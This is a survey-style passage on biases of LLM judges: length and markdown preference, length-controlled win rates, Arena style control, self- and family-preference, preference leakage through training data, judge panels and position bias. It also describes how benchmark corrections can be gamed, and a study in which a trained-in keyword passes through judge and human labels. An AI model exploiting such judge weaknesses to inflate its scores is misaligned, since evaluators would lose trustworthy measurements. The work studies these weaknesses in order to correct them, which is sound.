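Answers from models trained with different methods differ in more than length, so measuring length bias requires pairs of answers with the same content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) made 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. Other pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted one.

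| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's slight preference for short answers may be chance. The difference between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance. The results for these judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, show that a length correction designed for one judge may not suit another.

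Soumik also tested the judges on 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut short, and all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that favored longer answers would also pass this test, so the result is more informative for Claude and GPT-4o, which favored complete answers but not padded ones.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. Soumik therefore asked two people to judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, close to the 53% for GPT-4o. The other four model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap between the people and those four judges is wide.

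Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether length can overturn a correct verdict. They started with pairs in which people had marked one answer as better. A language model then shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, with instructions to leave the rest of the content alone. They kept the 291 pairs in which a stronger model found that the better answer was still better. They made another 304 pairs in the same way to test formatting, and counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

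| Judge | Overturned by length | Overturned by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |

Newer judges did much better than GPT-3.5, but o4-mini still changed almost a third of its correct verdicts when the worse answer became longer. These percentages probably overstate the bias of the best judges, because some verdicts change for other reasons. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. A pure bias towards the worse answer would have produced few changes from wrong to right.

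Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that newer judges' verbosity ratings track answer length more closely than people's ratings do. The study collected 2,500 answers from 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers for verbosity and four other traits, and 151 people rated a subset. Across the 25 models, the correlation between verbosity ratings and words per answer was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people.

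Contreras sees this as an example of verbosity bias, but the figures don't show that the judges reward length, because the judges were rating how verbose the answers were, not how good. Much of the gap may also come from noise in the human ratings, whose reliability was only 0.31. The standard correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability, raises 0.44 to about 0.79. The judges' ratings of individual answers on responsiveness, the trait closest to general helpfulness, correlated only weakly with length and formatting (0.16 at most).

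### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled win rate to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They did this after finding how easily a prompt could change AlpacaEval scores. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

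Their method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, it predicts

$$P(\text{judge prefers } m)=\sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\right)$$

The three terms add up to the log-odds of a win, which is the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the log-odds into a probability.

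The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general advantage of the model over the baseline. It is the same on every prompt.

In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and two give 0.96. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.

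The prompt term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects this comparison. Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ once from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change old scores.

The controlled win rate sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over the prompts:

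$$\text{controlled win rate}=100\times\operatorname{mean}_x\ \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a model gains 0.1 in log-odds from quality and 0.5 from length on every prompt, and the prompt term is zero. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 64.6%, and its controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52.5%. A second model gains 0.3 from quality and writes answers as long as the baseline's, so both of its win rates are 57.4%. The second model therefore ranks below the first on raw win rate but above it on controlled win rate.

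On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the length correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07), and the new correlation, like those for other judges, comes from models of very different ability. The correction did matter for trained variants. One Mistral model trained with DPO and another trained with KTO each fell eight places, and both wrote answers about a quarter longer than the baseline's.

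Asking a model to be concise or detailed also changed its score less after the correction, though the reduction varied by model. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank from 41 points to 10. For Claude 2.1 it shrank only from 15 to 12, and for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 14 to 12. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since concise answers can leave out useful information. The regression's estimate of the effect of length may also be off, because $\phi_m$ is fitted to prompts on which a model's answers happened to be longer or shorter than the baseline's.

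Cheaters can exploit this dependence. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for strong answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many wins at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, and the official version includes this penalty.

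### Style control on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard uses a similar correction that began on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks models from users' votes: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\left(r_A-r_B+\sum_k c_k z_k\right)$$

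Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $k$, and $c_k$ is that feature's effect. The ranking uses only the strengths. LMSYS first divides each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescales the features to make their coefficients comparable. Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, this one uses the same coefficients for every model.

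For human votes, the coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard to reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's preferences. They reported 98.6% agreement with it, though some of that may arise because the judge model and the human voters like the same style. The benchmark's documentation, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, describes style control as a later addition, and a paper that reports only the standard Arena-Hard win rate has not used it.

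### Does the correction remove real quality?

A longer answer may contain a useful example or a missing step, and the regression cannot separate the value of that content from a preference for length. If 0.3 of the 0.5 log-odds attributed to length in the worked example above came from useful content, the model's real advantage would be 0.4 log-odds. A fair win rate would then be 59.9%, which is lower than the raw 64.6% but higher than the controlled 52.5%.

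LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step can make an answer both longer and better. The votes alone cannot show how much of length's effect is bias, so LMSYS proposes randomized experiments to find out.

Hu and colleagues checked the correction against human judgments. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts under three instructions. Twenty-five researchers and professionals with expertise in language models then compared those answers with the model's ordinary ones.

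| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge, raw | Win rate, judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human win rate in every case. The controlled win rate was even slightly lower for the answers people liked best than for the ordinary ones. People also favor length, so this does not prove that the raw win rate measures quality. Still, people chose the concise answers only 11% of the time, so those answers probably lost something besides length.

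In other tests, the judge did not favor answers just for having more words. When Hu and colleagues repeated GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times, the repeated version's win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Adding broad, unrelated details also lowered the win rate. The judge seems to have responded mainly to the amount of information, although more information is not always better. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a long discussion, while people preferred a short answer.

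The researchers recommend comparing answers of similar length from the start, as they did with TÜLU 2. With length-matched baselines, the judge's win rates were within about one point of the human ones for all three instructions. But this method doesn't reward a model for choosing a suitable length, because a model that rambles is compared with a baseline that is just as long. Word limits may also make the baseline worse. When GPT-4 Turbo was given a limit of 200–400 words, its answers were almost as long on average as its ordinary ones, but won only 47% of comparisons with them.

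### Other habits of style

AlpacaEval's correction has no term for formatting, so it can remove a preference for markdown only to the extent that formatted answers are also longer. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the preferences for formatting and length overlapped considerably. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS controlled for length as well as formatting. But in Soumik's results, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favored markdown and did not favor long answers, so a length correction would leave most of its stylistic bias in place.

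Arena-Hard's style control covers formatting but not tone. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the Chatbot Arena version to count emojis and measure how positive an answer sounds, because newer models had become more expressive. Each added control raises the same problem as controlling for length, since a friendly tone may accompany a better answer. Someone also has to notice a habit before it can be controlled for, so a training method can still gain from teaching a model a style that the controls don't cover.

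### The case for length control

Dubois and colleagues do not claim to solve these problems. They state that their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length, and that it does not correct other biases, though researchers can add other features to the same regression. They defend the correction mainly on the practical ground that a benchmark developers use as a target has to resist attempts to inflate scores, even if the correction sometimes removes credit for real quality. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference for longer answers, but developers then raised their scores in ways that would probably not have impressed people as much.

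Hu and colleagues' results damage this argument less than they first appear to. The researchers told one model to write more or less, which changes content as well as length. AlpacaEval's ranking moved closer to the human one when the effect of length was removed, but it should have become worse if length were mostly a sign of quality in ordinary use. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* found something similar after removing the estimated effect of length from the scores of 33 reward models. Their performance on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models recognize better answers, rose by 3.11 points on average, and their rankings on AlpacaEval came closer to human preferences.

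These improvements are averages over many models, so they do not guarantee that the correction is right for a particular pair of training methods. The correction is most convincing when it leaves the order unchanged. SimPO's lead over DPO on Mistral-7B was 9.0 points before the correction and 7.8 after it, so length probably does not explain the result. On Llama 3, the correction produced almost all of SimPO's lead, so the case for SimPO there depends on whether DPO's extra words were useful.

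## Do judges favour models that resemble them?

A judge may favour an answer because it resembles what the judge would have written. This bias takes three forms. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, such as a smaller version of the judge. Preference leakage inflates the scores of models trained on data from the judge or a close relative of it, even if those models belong to a different family.

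Self-preference alone is unlikely to change which of two training methods ranks higher. On AlpacaEval 2, where the judge is also the baseline, it should lower every candidate's win rate. Preference leakage is a bigger threat, because some methods may transfer more of the judge's preferences to the models they train. But most research so far concerns self-preference, and it shows that favouritism is hard to distinguish from good judgment.

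### Early evidence

By 2023 researchers had noticed that GPT-4 seemed to rate its own answers highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Each model summarized 2,000 news articles, then compared its summaries with those by the other two models and by people, without author labels. The models tended to favour their own summaries.

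The study had no human ratings of quality, but the models' verdicts contradicted each other. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summary over GPT-3.5's for 70% of the articles, and GPT-3.5 chooses its own for 60% of the same articles. These shares add up to 130%, so at least one model must be overrating its own summaries. The sum was above 100% for every pair of models in the study. The evidence is weakest for Llama 2, which reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places.

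The models could also pick out their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time, and the researchers suspected that this ability causes self-preference.

### Why raw self-preference proves little

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If GPT-4 writes the better answer to 80% of prompts, a perfect judge would choose GPT-4's answer 80% of the time, and GPT-4 should do the same when it is the judge.

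Comparing a judge's choices with people's gives only partial evidence of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers, but only 42.5% of the votes for the other model's. This gap may overstate the bias, because GPT-4 had won 88% of the votes, and some of its few losses were probably close calls or careless votes.

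Questions with known answers give a firmer standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers to math, knowledge and coding questions with those of seven other models. They analysed pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong on the math problems, so when it chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

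Even the 86% is not necessarily favoritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognize the right solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the excess as self-preference:

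$$\text{excess}=P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer})-P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. When the researchers repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, although they tested only 163 summaries.

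The control may remove bias that matters when comparing models on a benchmark. Another model's wrong answer can contain the same mistake as the judge's own answer. If the judge accepts that mistake from any model, this counts as poor judging under the control rather than self-preference, but models that share the judge's mistakes still gain an unearned advantage.

Some newer judges are more likely to pass their own failing code than other models' failing code, perhaps because a model that misreads a task when writing a program misreads it again when checking the program. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether programs would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet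 4.5, while Qwen3 235B showed no self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, and its ratio could reach 20 only because it wrongly passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failing code. Among programs of similar difficulty, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 wherever there were cases to compare.

Open-ended tasks have no such tests, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, with the majority verdict of five judges from different families. Compared with how each judge scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none.

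In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models. They then tested each model as a judge on pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. More capable models often showed no less self-preference bias than weaker ones, and sometimes showed more.

It is also unclear whether more reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent improvement once they applied their control. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on an instruction-following test.

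### Preference for related and similar models

A judge's preference for its own model family is just as easy to confuse with quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from every pair of those families. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows the average share of comparisons each family won.

| Family | Share won, judge from the same family | Share won, other three judges |
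|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Comparing the two columns shows that the Qwen and Yi families each gained 7.6 points from having a judge from their own family. The first column alone makes the Qwen judge look biased and the Yi judge look fair, because it doesn't show that the other judges also favoured Qwen's answers and favoured Yi's least. The average gain over all four families was 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2 top ten was 1.09 points. Two people also judged a subset of the answers, and their judgments did not account for the gain.

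Judges can also favor models outside their own family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Their measure has the form

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also depends on which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option.

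Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

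A judge's preference for its own model family should mostly cancel out when researchers train copies of one model with different methods, because all the copies are equally related to the judge. It matters more when researchers compare their own model with published models from other families.

### Recognition or familiarity?

One explanation for these biases is that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both became more than 90% accurate, and self-preference rose as recognition improved. When the researchers attached false author labels to summaries from one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own. The labels had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2. The researchers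 acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated authorship from writing style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 of 200 story elements and then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Because the elements were ready-made, the selections had no writing style to recognize, but a simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

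Without authorship labels, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, but most other judges also rated those selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that barely varied their scores, average self-preference was zero. Calling a selection "your own" rather than another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. However, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do not tell judges who wrote an answer.

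The other explanation is familiarity. A language model gives each word or word fragment, called a token, a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity summarizes how surprising the model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. Models usually assign low perplexity to their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether the judge or another model had written the answer. The researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

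Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern across families. The judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from their own family and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When they accounted for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that the style of the answers and the judge's own post-training data influence self-preference.

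For comparisons of training methods, familiarity seems the more important explanation. A judge can favour familiar text without knowing which model wrote it, and training a model on data the judge produced can make that model's outputs more familiar to the judge.

### How preference leaks through training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each model's answers. Neither starting model had earlier post-training that could have carried over another model's style. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

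On AlpacaEval 2, the winner depended on the judge. GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The researchers turned such disagreements into a leakage score. If $a$ is a student's win rate with its own teacher as the judge, $b$ is its win rate with the rival teacher as the judge, and $m$ is the average of the two, then with ties split equally the score simplifies to

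$$\text{leakage score}=\frac{a-b}{4m(1-m)}$$

Here the score is 18.4%. When the students are about evenly matched, $m$ is close to one half and the score is roughly the gap between the two judges' win rates.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the score for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so leakage does not affect every pair of judges. The score shows only that each judge favours its own student, not which judge is wrong. To find out, three people compared answers to 100 questions. By their standard, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

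Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and Mistral students showed that leakage depends on the training and on how closely the judge is related to the teacher.

| What the students learned from | Judges | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, through SFT | the teachers themselves | 23.6% |
| Answers, through SFT | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Answers, through SFT | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |
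| Preference labels, through DPO | the models that gave the labels | 5.2% |
| Four examples in the prompt, no training | the models that wrote the examples | −2.7% |

The DPO experiment has the setup closest to that of most papers on preference optimization. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written examples. This model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a teacher model, either GPT-4o or Gemini, marked the better one. The training data therefore included the teacher's choices but none of its writing, which probably explains why the leakage was much smaller. The leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

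Leakage can also pass through a chain of models. When a fine-tuned student wrote the training data for a new student, the score was still about 20%. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data reduced leakage proportionally, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, so recognition is an unlikely cause of the bias. A small classifier told the three groups of students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the teachers had left detectable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Correcting for length or markdown would therefore remove only part of the effect.

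### When GPT-4 labels the data and judges the result

Many comparisons of training methods meet the conditions for leakage. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and Meng and colleagues trained their Mistral-7B models on that data before GPT-4 Turbo judged them. Whether this distorts the ranking depends on how much each method learns from the labels besides quality. A simple model of the verdicts is

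$$P(\text{judge prefers method } m\text{'s answer})=\sigma(q_m+\lambda f_m)$$

Here $q_m$ is the real quality of the model's answers relative to the baseline's. The term $f_m$ is how much the model has learned of features that GPT-4 likes regardless of quality, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the judge rewards them. The difference in log-odds between methods A and B is

$$(q_A-q_B)+\lambda(f_A-f_B)$$

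If both methods learn these features equally well, the second part is zero and the order is correct. For example, if both have a quality of −1.5, their fair win rate is 18.2%. If leakage adds 0.2 to each, both win rates rise to 21.4%. The methods still tie, as they should, but both win rates are 3.2 points too high when compared with that of an SFT model that never saw the labels. Sharing data therefore protects the ranking of the methods better than it protects the claim that preference optimization improved the model.

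If method A fits the labels more closely and leakage adds 0.4 for it, its win rate becomes 25.0%, which is 3.6 points above B's even though its answers are no better. This could happen if A trains for longer, uses a higher learning rate or has a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. SimPO may differ from DPO here because it has no reference model to limit that movement. But a method that fits the labels more closely also learns more from the correct ones, so a higher win rate can reflect both real improvement and leakage.

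Leakage probably does not explain all of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues found an average leakage score of 5.2% for DPO when the same model labelled the data and judged the results, whereas the judge here, GPT-4 Turbo, is only a close relative of the GPT-4 that labelled UltraFeedback. Their score also compares models trained on different labels, while two methods that share labels would differ only in how much each absorbs from them. A lead of one or two points would be less secure. Li and colleagues did not test SimPO or other alternatives to DPO.

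In AlpacaFarm, using one GPT-4 prompt as both labeller and judge put the wrong method first, even though the methods shared labels. The error came largely from the consistency of GPT-4's labels, so style may have had little to do with it.

The protection disappears when a new method comes with its own data. If GPT-4 writes the answers for the new method while the older methods use human-written ones, the comparison resembles the SFT experiment, where leakage was largest. The result might reflect the source of the data more than the algorithm.

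### Does a panel of judges help?

Researchers can reduce these biases by combining judges from different families. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five such judges on an instruction-following test. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though it still showed some. Averaging the judges' scores also helps. If one of four judges gives a model from its own family an extra 6.7 points and the others are neutral, the model's average score rises by only 1.7 points.

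The choice of judges still matters. Awuni and colleagues compared panels with a reference panel that had one judge from each of their four model families. When a panel included a judge related to only one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the reference panel's. For models trained on UltraFeedback, what matters is the judge's relationship to GPT-4, whatever family the trained models belong to. A panel of several OpenAI models would do little to remove the bias towards GPT-4's preferences, while judges from other developers would help if they had not learned those preferences from GPT-4's data.

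Judges that make the same mistakes also add little to one another. If the errors of $n$ judges all have the same correlation $r$ with each other, averaging them reduces random error only as much as

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about two. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a panel of the best available judges may be less diverse than its list of developers suggests.

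Judges can also agree in preferring answers that contain an unwanted bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" whether or not the word was relevant. GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers, and the researchers paired the highest-ranked answer to each prompt with the lowest-ranked. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Human raters showed the same pattern, at 36% and 1.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro largely agreed with GPT-4.1 in pairwise comparisons. After DPO on these pairs, every answer contained the keyword, and the model's win rate had risen.

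The judge and the people may not have liked the keyword itself. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. In the training pairs, the keyword appeared in better answers, and a preference label does not record why an answer won. Additional judges would probably have given the same labels, so their agreement would not have revealed what the model was learning.

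## Does the ranking survive a change of order, prompt, baseline or judge?

A verdict can depend on how the comparison was set up as well as on the answers themselves. The setup includes which answer the judge reads first, how its instructions are worded, which baseline is used and which model is the judge. If another reasonable setup would have ranked the training methods differently, the published ranking is weak evidence about the methods.

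### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers usually measure it by having the judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from models A and B this way. It picks A's answer in both orders on 40 pairs, picks B's in both orders on 30, and changes its verdict on the other 30. The flip rate, the share of pairs with a changed verdict, is 30%.

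The flip rate doesn't show whether the judge leans towards one position. If the judge chose whichever answer came first on all 30 reversed pairs, the first answer won 130 of the 200 comparisons, or 65%. If it chose the first answer on 15 of those pairs and the second answer on the other 15, the first answer won exactly half. A second measure captures the difference:

$$\text{position bias}=\left|\,\text{share of comparisons won by the first answer}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

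It is 0.15 for the first judge, which has a real bias, and 0 for the second, which is only undecided about some pairs.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used this measure on 21 judges in March and April 2026, with answers from MT-Bench. Bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.053 for GPT-4.1, 0.083 for the newer GPT-5.4, and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Several recent papers on training methods use GPT-4.1 as their judge. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these models might show more or less bias in normal use.

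Flip rates vary more and depend heavily on the material. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertising, eight judges changed 31.4% of their verdicts on average, and none changed fewer than 24%. Long answers seem especially difficult. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% of the pairs in another.

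Much of this variation probably comes from how close the answers are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students to understand. Most reversals involved texts with similar ranks, and judges that reversed more verdicts did not necessarily produce worse overall rankings. Order therefore matters most when the models are closely matched, as they often are in comparisons of training methods.

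A judge's position bias can change direction from one study to another, so a researcher can't look it up and subtract it. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, GPT-4o-mini favored the second position on 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected its verdict, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The size of the bias can change too. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second summary in *BayesJudge*, yet its bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041.

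Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. When Norman and colleagues repeated their comparisons, Qwen 3 8B had the most stable verdicts of all the judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias.

### Judging each pair in both orders

The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and accept a preference only if the judge picks the same answer both times. In the example above, A has 40 consistent wins, 30 consistent losses and 30 reversals. If each reversal counts as a tie worth half a win, A's win rate is (40 + 15) / 100, or 55%. If the reversals are dropped, A's win rate is 40 / 70, or 57.1%. If the biased judge had seen each pair only once, A's win rate would have been 70% with A's answers first and 40% with B's first.

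With $w$ consistent wins, $l$ consistent losses and $n$ pairs in total, the two ways of handling reversals give

$$\text{counted as half: } \frac{1}{2}+\frac{w-l}{2n}\qquad\qquad \text{dropped: } \frac{1}{2}+\frac{w-l}{2(w+l)}$$

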